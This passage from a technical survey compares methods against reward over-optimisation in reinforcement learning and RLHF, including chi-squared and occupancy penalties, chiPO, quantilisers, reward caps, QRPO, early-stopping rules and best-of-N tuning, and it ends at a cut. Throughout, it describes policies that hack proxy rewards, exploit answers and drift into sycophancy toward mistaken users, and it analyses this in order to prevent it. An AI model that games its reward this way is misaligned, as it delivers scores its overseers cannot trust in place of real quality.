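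Small differences between two policies' actions can add up over many steps. Suppose the base policy leaves a safe state with probability 0.1% at each step and the new policy leaves it with probability 0.2%. The KL divergence between their actions is only 0.0004 nats per step, but after 1,000 steps the base policy has a 37% chance of still being in the safe state and the new policy has a 14% chance. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar case to prove that no penalty on the average f-divergence between actions (a family that includes KL and χ²) can guarantee an improvement in true reward, whatever the penalty's weight. The proof concerns averages over time. The KL summed over those 1,000 steps is 0.17 nats, which does reveal the drift.

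Nobody can compute an occupancy measure directly in a complicated environment, so the algorithm, ORPO, trains a discriminator network to tell states and actions visited by the current policy from those visited by the base policy. If the discriminator is perfect, its output d is the log ratio of the two occupancy measures, and χ² is the average of exp(d) − 1 under the current policy. Each round of training collects episodes from both policies, updates the discriminator, subtracts a multiple of exp(d) from the reward and then runs PPO.

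Because the penalty depends on the exponential of d, a small error in d becomes a large error in the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues had to clip the discriminator's contribution to the reward and drop the most extreme 1% of values at each end when they estimated χ². Without clipping, numerical errors stopped training. Changing the clipping range tenfold in either direction made little difference to the results. But clipping limits the penalty on the states that the base policy visits least, so the algorithm no longer has the full guarantee.

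### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations that Pan and colleagues had used to study reward hacking. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and the insulin proxy puts the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health. Laidlaw and colleagues also used a gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. They added an RLHF task with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy, a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward.

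The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty weight. For occupancy, it shows the better of two versions, one based on states alone and one on states and actions. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
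| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −10.24 | −48.9 | – | 7.62 |
| χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −10.68 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Training without a penalty led to reward hacking in every task, and every type of penalty prevented most of the damage. Measuring occupancy instead of actions made the larger difference. In the insulin task, penalties on actions left the policy slightly worse than the base policy, while the best occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, no penalty achieved more than about a fifth of the corresponding improvement.

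The evidence for χ² over KL is weaker. With occupancy measures, χ² was clearly better only in the gridworld, slightly better in the traffic and insulin tasks, and worse than KL in the pandemic task. (For the gridworld, the paper's main table lists 7.07 for the KL penalty, but its full results include the 7.62 shown here.) The experimenters also chose each weight using the true reward, which a developer can't do, so it matters how sensitive the results are to that choice.

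In the RLHF task, χ² was much less sensitive to the penalty weight than KL. It beat the base policy at every weight from 0.0008 to 0.08, a hundredfold range, while KL beat it only at 0.025 and 0.08. With each method at its best weight and GPT-4o mini as the judge, the χ² policy won 52.8% of comparisons against the base policy and the KL policy won 51.5%. The χ² runs ranged from 52.0% to 54.0%, while one KL run fell to 11.9%. The median improvements are small, and the stability of χ² is more impressive.

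The way the experiment implemented its penalties weakens this comparison. It added log w + 1/w − 1 to the training loss for KL, and w + 1/w − 2 for χ². Each term equals its divergence on average, but its gradient can differ from the divergence's gradient. If the code differentiates the terms in the ordinary way on newly sampled outputs, the KL term's average gradient is that of KL(π0‖π), with the two policies swapped. The χ² term's is half the correct gradient plus the gradient of the swapped KL. The swapped KL mostly penalises a policy for abandoning the base policy's outputs. If an output's probability rises from one in a million to one in two, the swapped KL gives a penalty of 0.69 nats, compared with 6.2 nats for the usual KL. An ordinary KL penalty might therefore have done better than the one in this experiment.

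In all four simulations, the best weight for the χ² penalty on occupancy was a fifth of the proxy's standard deviation, which is what the theorem would recommend for a correlation of about 0.98. Halving that weight in the traffic task barely changed the median, but the results varied so much between runs that at least one run must have hacked the reward.

### A changed loss for preference training

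DPO has no separate reward to penalise, so a different divergence has to enter through its loss. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, worked out how. KL and χ² are both f-divergences, which means that each averages a convex function f of the ratio w over the base policy. KL uses f(w) = w·log w. Huang and colleagues define χ² with an extra factor of one half, so that f(w) = (w − 1)²/2. When training penalises an f-divergence with weight β, the optimal policy satisfies

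U(y) = β·f′(w(y)) + a constant,

provided that the penalty stops every output from reaching probability zero. The slope f′ therefore decides how fast a high-scoring output can grow. KL has a logarithmic slope, so ratios grow exponentially with reward. The slope of χ² is linear, and so are its ratios. A steeper function, such as w³, would let ratios grow only with the square root of reward. Total variation has a constant slope once w exceeds 1 and puts no limit on ratios at all, which explains why it sends probability straight to the highest-scoring output.

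The equation fails for χ² because χ² can drive an output's probability to zero. Huang and colleagues solve this by adding an ordinary KL penalty, which keeps every probability positive. The combined slope is w + log w. Their method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), replaces β·log w in DPO with β·(w + log w) for both answers in each comparison, then clips the difference between the two results. If scores span a range R, no output's ratio can exceed roughly 1 + R/β. With KL alone, the limit is exp(R/β). In the three-answer example, R is 3, so at β = 0.25 these limits are about 13 and 163,000.

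The guarantee for χPO uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality again. Suppose a learned reward has a mean squared error of ε² when it predicts reward differences between two outputs from the base policy. Its average error on another policy's outputs is then at most about √((1 + χ²)·ε²), where χ² is that policy's χ² divergence from the base policy. Unlike KL divergence, χ² divergence therefore limits the factor by which the reward model's error can grow on the new policy's outputs.

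Let C be 1 + χ² for some comparison policy, with χ² as defined at the start of this section, and let n be the number of labelled comparisons. With high probability, χPO's shortfall in true reward against that policy is at most of the order of

√(C/n) + β·C + 1/(β·n),

leaving out factors for the size of the model class and the range of rewards. The middle term is the cost of caution and the last is the harm from over-optimisation. With a suitable β the total is of order √(C/n). For the base policy itself C is 1, so with enough data χPO can't end up much worse than where it started. For DPO, known guarantees depend on how well the data cover every policy that training could reach.

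An example in the paper shows how DPO and χPO differ. One answer is safe, with base probability one half and true reward 0.5. Two rare answers each have base probability 1/(2n), one with true reward 1 and the other with 0. A worthless answer takes up the remaining probability. With n comparisons, there is a fair chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, so the learner has no way to distinguish them and may pick the wrong one as the best. If it does, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.072, DPO gives the bad answer half the time and χPO gives it 0.4% of the time. A larger β helps DPO, but its true reward doesn't exceed about 0.47, while χPO reaches 0.49 at β = 0.072.

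The guarantee assumes that labellers choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula with the true reward as the score, so it covers only errors from having too few comparisons. If labellers systematically prefer flattery, flattery counts as quality under the theorem. The bound's hidden factors also grow exponentially with the range of rewards. The best β depends on C for the policy one hopes to match, and Huang and colleagues write that it is unclear how to choose β from data. Choosing β without regard to C gives a weaker bound of order C/√n. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can have such a guarantee if preferences don't follow from scores, for example when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

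They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as judge. The table shows win rates against a baseline, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

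The two methods are indistinguishable at DPO's standard setting (first row). χPO does better when training runs longer or β is smaller. Some of that advantage comes from comparing the methods at the same β, where χPO applies a χ² penalty on top of the KL penalty. The experiment shows that χPO tolerates badly chosen settings much better than DPO, but not that it beats a well-tuned DPO.

### What the stronger penalty costs

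For long texts, χ² is hard to estimate even when both policies' probabilities are known exactly. If a policy changes each token independently, KL adds up over the tokens, but 1 + χ² multiplies. A change with a χ² of 0.05 per token has a χ² of about 17,000 over 200 tokens, while its KL is at most 9.8 nats. Most of that χ² comes from outputs with very high probability ratios, and a batch of samples may contain none of them. The estimated penalty then stays small until one of these outputs is sampled and dominates the gradient.

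The penalty also slows learning when a rare output is good. Suppose the third answer in the example deserves its score, with V = 3. At λ = 0.16, the χ²-penalised policy has a true reward of 1.19, while the KL-penalised policy with the same KL has 1.53. The gap widens as the good output gets rarer. Producing a one-in-a-million output half the time requires a χ² of about 250,000. Developers who drop the KL penalty so that a model can learn long chains of reasoning would have more reason to object to the χ² penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) aims to restrict the policy less than KL does, by measuring distance in the internal representation of a specially trained reward model.

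A χ² penalty can do worse than a KL penalty when the base policy already makes an error often. In the earlier sycophancy example, raising agreement with a mistaken user from 50% to 88% produces a χ² divergence of only 0.58. With the χ² weight that worked best against the exploit (λ = 0.16), the policy agrees every time. With the KL penalty that has the same divergence in the three-answer example (β = 0.62), it would agree 83% of the time.

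The correlation condition excludes this case in principle, because on such a prompt U and V are negatively correlated under the base policy, and true reward falls from the first step. But Laidlaw and colleagues define the correlation over all prompts. A reward model can therefore have a high r overall and still favour the wrong answer on the misleading prompts where Shapira and colleagues found that agreement scored higher. The bound then protects the average true reward across all prompts while sycophancy grows on the misleading ones.

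## Caps, thresholds and early stopping

KL and χ² penalties limit the pursuit of a higher score, but a higher score always adds to the objective. Other methods stop pursuing the score at some point, either by treating all outputs above a threshold as equally good or by ending training or selection before the score reaches its maximum. Someone has to choose the threshold or stopping point, and how well they choose depends on the information they have.

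### Sampling from the top fraction

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a decision rule called the quantiliser, which picks at random from the better portion of a base distribution of actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, illustrates the problem with maximising by describing an agent that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash.

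For each prompt, the rule ranks the base policy's outputs by proxy reward and keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. It then samples from the kept outputs in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1 the rule is the same as the base policy, and a smaller q means more optimisation pressure. A developer can approximate the rule by drawing 1,000 outputs from the base policy and picking one at random from the top 1,000q.

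The guarantee has a short proof. Scaling the kept probabilities up so that they sum to one means dividing them by q, so no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

π_q(y) ≤ π0(y)/q.

Let c(y) be any measure of harm that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(y) and summing over outputs gives

E_q[c] ≤ (1/q)·E0[c].

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base policy's. This bound holds for every c, so using it doesn't require knowing what the harm is or where the reward errors lie. For the bound to hold for every c, a policy can't make any output more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does, because a harm that occurs only in that output would break the bound. Among all policies within this limit, the quantiliser has the highest expected proxy reward, because it gives the best-scoring outputs as much probability as the limit allows.

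The table applies the rule to the three-answer example, with best-of-N for comparison.

| Method | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | E[U] | E[V] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser, q = 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | −1.00 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 1.10 | 0.79 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1.95 | 0.05 |

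The quantiliser's highest true reward is 0.93, at q = 0.3, where the KL divergence is 1.20 nats. At almost the same divergence, the χ² penalty reached 0.81 and the KL penalty 0.06. The quantiliser does better because it doesn't favour the exploit over the good answer for scoring higher, so both become 3.3 times as common. With q = 0.3, an output with a base probability of one in a million can rise to at most 3.3 in a million, while another policy with the same χ² divergence could produce it up to 0.15% of the time.

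Best-of-N has a similar guarantee. It can return an output only if that output is among the N draws. The probability of this is at most N times the output's probability under the base policy, so expected harm is at most N times the base policy's.

Both guarantees are relative to the base policy. If the base policy does serious harm once in 10,000 outputs, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 may do it once in 100. The guarantees also apply only to the unit being selected, such as a single message. If a chatbot applies q = 0.5 separately to each of 20 messages, some conversations can become about a million (2^20) times as likely as under the base policy. The limit applies to good outputs too. For a quantiliser to give a one-in-a-million answer half the time, q must be 0.000002, and harm can then be 500,000 times as frequent.

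### A cap does the same job

A simpler idea is to cap the score by replacing U with min(U, c), so that outputs scoring above c earn no extra reward. If training maximises the capped score with a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy keeps the base policy's relative odds among outputs at or above the cap, because their capped scores are equal. As β falls to zero, the probability of outputs below the cap also falls to zero, leaving the base policy restricted to outputs that score at least c. This is a quantiliser with q equal to the total probability of those outputs under the base policy.

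In the example, a cap of 1 gives the good answer and the exploit the same score. Optimising fully then gives exactly the policy for q = 0.3, with a true reward of 0.93. Lowering β never reduces the true reward under this cap. At β = 0.25, the capped policy has a true reward of 0.90, compared with −0.98 for the uncapped policy.

Setting the cap too high is worse than setting it too low. In this example, any cap between 0 and 1 leads to the same limit, although with more answers a low cap would also erase differences between mediocre and good ones. A cap even slightly above 1 still gives the exploit the highest reward, so full optimisation eventually finds it. The KL penalty is also necessary, however small. Without it, a policy that always gives the good answer and one that always gives the exploit both receive the maximum reward of 1, so the objective does not favour either.

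### Thresholds under heavy-tailed errors

Raising the cap is equivalent to lowering q. Kwa and colleagues examined the effect in two further theorems, which keep only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold t and let t grow. Both assume that true reward and error are independent. If the error is subexponential (a slightly stricter condition than heavy-tailed) and true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, average true reward returns to its base-policy level. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and true reward has no upper limit, average true reward grows without limit.

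As a simple example of the difference, suppose half of the base policy's outputs have a true reward of 1 and the other half have a true reward of 0. The table gives the average true reward for two error distributions. In the first, the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for t ≥ 1. The second is normal with variance 1.

| q | Heavy-tailed error | Normal error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
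| 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 0.012 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| 0.0012 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.51 | 0.995 |

In the last row, the heavy-tailed scores are above 100. A good output scores that high only if its error is above 99, and a bad one only if its error is above 100. These errors are almost equally likely, so the score no longer separates good outputs from bad ones. With normal errors, the extra point a bad output needs makes it far less likely to reach an extreme score.

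Heavy tails therefore cause the same problem for a threshold as for the KL penalty, and a stricter threshold can make the result worse. But the decline stops at the base policy's average of 0.5, and a low cap avoids most of it. A cap of 2 gives the result in the first row. Neither theorem covers errors that depend on quality, such as the exploit's error.

Kwa and colleagues accept that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but they object that bounding can itself create errors. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with rewards clipped to a fixed interval has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. In Atari games, by contrast, researchers routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1. Capping only high rewards would preserve the incentive to avoid large losses, but it would still discard real gains. If the third answer in the example deserves its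 score (V = 3), the cap of 1 limits true reward to 1.07 when 3 was available.

### Rewarding rank instead of score

A fixed cap is hard to choose when the same score means different things for different prompts. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) gets round this by replacing U with the quantile reward u, the share of the base policy's outputs for the same prompt that score no higher than the output being rewarded. For every prompt, u lies between 0 and 1.

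Their main purpose was computational. DPO compares pairs of outputs because the normalising constant Z is normally too hard to estimate. With raw rewards that follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, they calculate that a reasonable estimate would take about 10^40 samples. If scores vary continuously, however, u is uniformly distributed under the base policy, whatever the reward model, and

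Z = β·(exp(1/β) − 1).

Their algorithm, QRPO, can therefore fit the optimal policy from single outputs, each with its own reward.

The change also limits the effect of reward errors. The highest possible ratio of new to old probability is exp(1/β)/Z, which is very close to 1/β when β is small. With β = 0.1, no output becomes more than about ten times as likely, however far its raw score lies above the rest. This is nearly the quantiliser's guarantee with q = β. Using log u instead of u makes the ratio proportional to u^(1/β), which gives exactly best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1. Matrenok and colleagues use this connection to interpret QRPO's optimum as approximately best-of-N.

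In the three-answer example, the quantile rewards are 0.70 for the ordinary answer, 0.99 for the good one and 1.00 for the exploit. The exploit's lead over the good answer shrinks from 2 points to 0.01. True reward is 0.91 at β = 0.05 and 0.02 at β = 0.003, so over-optimisation still occurs, but much later than with raw scores.

QRPO does not need the true reward for this. It estimates u from reference outputs, and Matrenok and colleagues used between one and 20 per prompt. A sample this small cannot distinguish the top ranks. With 20 reference outputs, the good answer and the exploit get the same estimated reward 82% of the time, because the sample usually contains no exploit. A coarse estimate therefore works like a cap for outputs too rare to appear reliably in the sample.

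The experiments compared QRPO with DPO and two related methods. With QRPO, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained on one dataset won 50.6% of comparisons on a chat benchmark after a correction for length, against 49.2% for the best alternative. For a second training dataset, the figures were 49.8% and 47.0%. The methods performed about equally on a Mistral model. These results show that QRPO is a competitive training method, but they do not test whether ranks prevent over-optimisation, because the experiments do not track a separate true reward as optimisation pressure increases. The paper also reports reduced length bias, but this does not come from the bounded reward, since a method that uses differences in raw scores showed it too. Most of the best models were trained with a weak penalty such as β = 0.003, which sets a loose ratio limit of 333.

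### A target for the average score

Developers often add several rewards together, for example for fluency and for relevance. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz and colleagues found that each component in such a combination has a point beyond which higher scores go with worse evaluations. Where this point lies depends strongly on how the components correlate, so a threshold found for one component alone may be wrong for the combination.

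Their method gives each component a target and lets training adjust its weight. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with a single learned reward model, which keeps the policy close to the base policy while the reward meets its target τ. In symbols, training looks for a policy π and a weight μ in

−KL(π‖π0) + μ·(E[U] − τ).

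The weight μ, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the average reward is below the target and falls while it is above. If the reward has several components, each has its own multiplier, so a component that has reached its target stops influencing the policy while the others continue to do so.

With a single reward, a target for the average score adds nothing to the set of policies that a KL penalty can reach. For a given μ, the best policy is π0(y)·exp(μ·U(y)), suitably normalised, which is π\* with β = 1/μ, so the target only selects a value of β. In the three-answer example, the best target is an average score of 0.64, which gives a true reward of 0.37, the KL penalty's maximum. A target of 1, the good answer's score, does worse because a policy can reach that average by mixing zeros and threes. The optimal policy for that target gives the exploit 17% of the time and has a true reward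 of 0.30, hardly above the base policy's 0.28. Limiting the average doesn't reduce the incentive to give any individual exploit. Capping each output's score at 1 does, and gives a true reward of 0.93.

Finding the target requires measuring true reward or a good substitute. The 2025 version trains a policy with no KL penalty, plots its scores against a gold model and uses the turning point as the target. That target may be too low. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, penalised policies reached a given proxy reward at a smaller KL, so a constrained run may hit the target before its gold reward has peaked. Moskovitz and colleagues also offer a search that finds the thresholds within a single run. This avoids the preliminary training but still requires a measure of quality other than the rewards being limited.

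### A geometric rule for when to stop

Early stopping usually means tracking a separate measure of quality and keeping the checkpoint that scores best on it. The proxy cannot serve as that measure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns that true reward may start to fall while the proxy is still rising, as it does in the three-answer example.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule that does not require measuring the true reward during training. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each state. The possible lists form a many-sided solid with a deterministic policy at each corner. Expected reward is a linear function on this solid, so each reward has one direction in which it rises fastest. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's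 direction measures how wrong the proxy is.

Suppose someone is walking across a room where true reward increases to the east and the proxy increases in a direction 60 degrees north of east. Walking in the proxy's direction also leads east, so both rewards rise. Then the walker meets a wall that runs from south-east to north-west. The walker can now gain more proxy reward only by following the wall north-west, which lowers true reward. The proxy still rises, but by 0.26 points per metre instead of 1.

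That drop in the rate of gain is the warning sign. Let θ be the largest plausible angle between the two rewards. The rule is to stop when

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) × (the proxy's steepest possible rate of gain).

While the rate stays above this level, the direction of travel is within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction and therefore within 90° of the true reward's direction, so true reward can't be falling. In the room, θ is 60° and the threshold is sin(60°), or about 0.87, so the rule stops the walker at the wall. It would also stop the walker there if true reward pointed 60° to the other side of the proxy, even though following the wall would then increase true reward.

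Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, including gridworlds and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and mixed them in different proportions to obtain proxies at different angles. Without early stopping, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, with smaller losses when θ was small. That is a large loss for a developer who can tolerate an occasional decline, since about four out of five cases did not have this problem even without the rule.

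The rule needs an estimate of the policy's occupancy measure and an upper bound on θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest deriving the bound from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. A bound that is too large only stops training too soon, but one that is too small can allow as much harm as having no rule.

The rule is also hard to apply to a language model, because the angle weights every possible output equally. In the three-answer example, subtracting the plain average from each set of scores leaves (−1.33, −0.33, 1.67) for U and (0, 1, −1) for V. The angle between them is 131 degrees, even though U and V have a correlation of 0.69 over the base policy's outputs. At more than 90 degrees, even the first step in the proxy's direction lowers true reward. For real text, the angle would depend mostly on strings that no model ever writes. The experiments started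 from a uniformly random policy, where equal weights make more sense.

### Choosing how hard to select

Selection among finished outputs is easier to control than training, because changing N takes no new training run. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use this in an algorithm called HedgeTune. It needs a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores, where the true scores may come from a stronger but more expensive judge. From these it estimates V(u), the average true reward of outputs at proxy rank u. Best-of-N then has an average true reward of

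∫ V(u)·N·u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

HedgeTune finds the N at which the derivative of this integral is zero. In the three-answer example, that N is 8.3, and the best whole number is 8.

The algorithm also tunes two softer rules. Soft best-of-N draws N outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward), so λ = 0 gives the base policy and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. Its turning point, much like that of π\*, is where the covariance between true reward and proxy rank is zero. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of outputs and keeps the best. For uniformly distributed rewards, it comes within 0.007 nats of the optimal KL-regularised policy, so developers can try different penalty weights without training a model for each.

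A theorem in the paper that appears to guarantee a safe search is stated too generally. According to the theorem, average true reward under best-of-N either moves in one direction as N grows or turns exactly once, for any bounded, non-negative true reward. But suppose true reward is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 80th percentiles of proxy reward and for those above the 99th, and 0 for all others. Average true reward then rises from 0.31 at N = 1 to 0.42 at N = 3, falls to 0.18 at N = 15 and climbs to 0.63 at N = 100. An algorithm that looks for a zero derivative could settle on the trough. The claim does hold if V(u) changes direction at most once, as in the three-answer example.

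Khalaf and colleagues first tested HedgeTune on 60,000 responses to one prompt, after reversing the relation between proxy and true reward among the top-scoring responses. With 5% of responses affected, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. In a more realistic test, they trained 44-million-parameter proxies on the preferences of a larger reward model and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. With some proxies, true reward rose and then fell as selection strengthened, and tuning kept selection near the peak. When a proxy was inversely related to true reward throughout, the best setting was the base policy.

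Calibration can miss rare errors. If the labelled outputs include no exploit, true reward appears to keep rising with N, and HedgeTune recommends the largest N available. However, an exploit that is absent from M random samples has a base probability below 3/M, with 95% confidence. Best-of-N multiplies that probability by at most N, so it returns the exploit at most about 3N/M of the time, or 2.4% with 1,000 labelled outputs and N = 8. Ordinary test samples therefore give a useful bound on how often the exploit appears if N is far below M. A KL penalty on raw scores does not limit the probability ratio, so the same samples give no such bound.

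The same N also has to apply to every prompt. Shapira and colleagues found that a larger N increased sycophancy on some prompts and reduced it on others, so the N that works best on average can be wrong for both groups.

### Errors that are already common

A limit on probability ratios gives little protection against an error that the base policy makes half the time. In the earlier sycophancy example, outputs that agree with the mistaken user score one point more than corrections, so a quantiliser with any q up to 0.5 always agrees. This at most doubles the harm, so the quantiliser's guarantee still holds, but it is of no use here.

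*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes the same point with an exact model of five outputs.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The base policy's true reward is 0.31. Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. The paper compares the KL-regularised optimum and best-of-N with a search that can adjust only one parameter, which shifts probability along a fixed scale from a to e, up to a set distance. This search represents methods such as prompt editing that can reach few policies.

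With proxy A, the limited search works as intended, giving a true reward of 0.60 at its furthest setting. The KL-regularised policy peaks at 0.67 but declines to 0.40 under the strongest pressure tested, and best-of-N peaks at 0.68 before falling towards 0.10. With proxy B, the limited search moves the policy in the opposite direction, so that it gives output a 92% of the time and true reward falls to 0.04. This policy is only 0.44 nats from the base policy, compared with 1.22 nats for the successful one under proxy A, so tightening a limit on distance would have ruled out the successful policy before the harmful one.

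Quantilisers show the same contrast. Under proxy A, q = 0.2 gives a true reward of 0.79, better than any of the three methods in the paper. Under proxy B, every q up to 0.5 gives a true reward of zero, and no q improves on the base policy by more than about 0.001.

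## Sampling in proportion to reward instead of maximising it

A capped reward leaves the outputs above the cap with the same relative odds as under the base policy, so training need not converge on one best answer. Other methods encourage variety directly by training a policy to produce each output with a probability that reflects its reward, rather than to find the output with the highest reward. Their developers mostly want to prevent mode collapse, in which a trained policy produces only one or a few of many equally good outputs. A policy trained to sample in proportion to reward might also suffer less from reward errors, because an overrated output would get a larger share of the probability but not all of it.

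### Why the leading answer pulls ahead

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace collapse to the way training updates probabilities. They give each outcome i a reward r_i and an adjustable number z_i, its logit, and set its probability p_i to exp(z_i) divided by the sum of all such terms. Gradient ascent on expected reward then changes each logit at the rate

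dz_i/dt = p_i·(r_i − r̄),

where r̄ is the current average reward. The factor p_i appears because training samples outcome i with probability p_i, so a common outcome collects more updates. For any two outcomes i and j,

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·(r_i − r̄) − p_j·(r_j − r̄).

Suppose two good answers have probabilities of 30% and 20% and the same reward, and a bad answer has the remaining 50%. Both good answers have the same advantage over the average, but the more likely one gains probability faster. By the time the bad answer has fallen to 1%, the good ones are at 82% and 17%. With further training, the ratio between them grows without limit.

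Sinha and colleagues conclude that maximising expected reward inevitably causes collapse, whatever the exploration strategy or regularisation, but their equation supports a weaker claim. If all outcomes have the same reward, every advantage is zero and no probability changes, although they say the more likely outcome would still increase its lead. Expected reward is also the same for every mixture of equally good answers, so the drift in the example comes from plain gradient ascent on the logits rather than from the objective. Their abstract gives a different rule, in which the log ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes in proportion to their difference in reward. This is how π\* changes as 1/β grows, and it would leave the two good answers at 59% and 40%. Adding a KL penalty changes the objective, and the new optimum gives some probability to everything the base policy can produce.

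An early lead also doesn't always last. In the three-answer example, the logit of the good answer initially rises at a rate of 0.20 and that of the exploit at 0.03, because the exploit is rare. In a numerical solution of the exact equations, the good answer reaches a probability of about 97% and true reward reaches about 0.96. But once the average proxy reward passes 1, the good answer's advantage turns negative, and the exploit eventually takes over. The factor p_i delays the rare error for a long time but doesn't prevent it.

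### Dividing reward by probability

Sinha and colleagues remove this factor by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which they call inverse probability scaling. The logits then change at the rate

dz_i/dt = r_i − p_i·R, where R is the sum of all rewards.

The policy stops changing when each outcome's probability p_i equals r_i/R, its reward divided by the total reward, so that probability is proportional to reward. If rewards are non-negative and not all zero, the policy converges to this distribution from any starting point. The proof uses the fact that training never increases the KL divergence from the reward-proportional distribution to the policy.

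The scaled objective is the average of r/p under the policy. This average equals R, the sum of the rewards, for every policy, so no policy scores higher than another. The method works because the gradient calculation treats the p in the denominator as a constant. Maximising Σ r_i·log p_i, which is ordinary supervised learning on outcomes weighted by reward, gives the same updates.

The practical algorithm, IPS-GRPO, estimates p_i from the group of outputs that GRPO samples for each prompt. It divides each reward by the outcome's share of the group, or by a small floor ε if the share is lower, and then runs GRPO as usual. If a group of eight contains one correct solution six times and another twice, ordinary GRPO gives all eight an advantage of zero. IPS-GRPO scales their rewards to 1.33 and 4, which gives advantages of −0.58 and 1.73, so the rarer solution becomes more likely. The method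 requires outcomes that repeat. If eight essays are all different, each has a share of one eighth, and the scaling cancels when GRPO normalises the rewards.

Sinha and colleagues first tested IPS-GRPO on a grid with several equally rewarding regions. On the two-dimensional grid, GRPO and FlowRL, a related method, put most of their probability on one region, while IPS-GRPO found all four. Its distance from the reward-proportional distribution was 0.003, against 0.028 for the others. In four dimensions, its advantage was much smaller, with a distance of 0.00037 against 0.00052.

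The second test, HypoSpace, gives a language model puzzles with many valid solutions, such as the causal graphs consistent with a set of observations. The reward is 1 for a valid solution and 0 otherwise. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model recovered the following shares of the valid solutions, averaged over five runs.

| | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
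| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, but the figure for causal graphs comes from the best of 15 combinations of group size and ε. The others range from 17.6% to 42.2%, with no steady trend. With groups of four, IPS-GRPO does little better than GRPO, probably because four samples give only a crude estimate of an outcome's probability.

In the third test, chemical language models designed molecules meant to bind to a coronavirus protein, resemble drugs and be possible to synthesise. At the stricter of two reward thresholds, IPS-GRPO found 1,580 distinct molecules, while REINVENT, an established method, found 418. When the synthesis could use only certain kinds of reaction, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 at the looser threshold and REINVENT found 1.

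### What flow-based methods match

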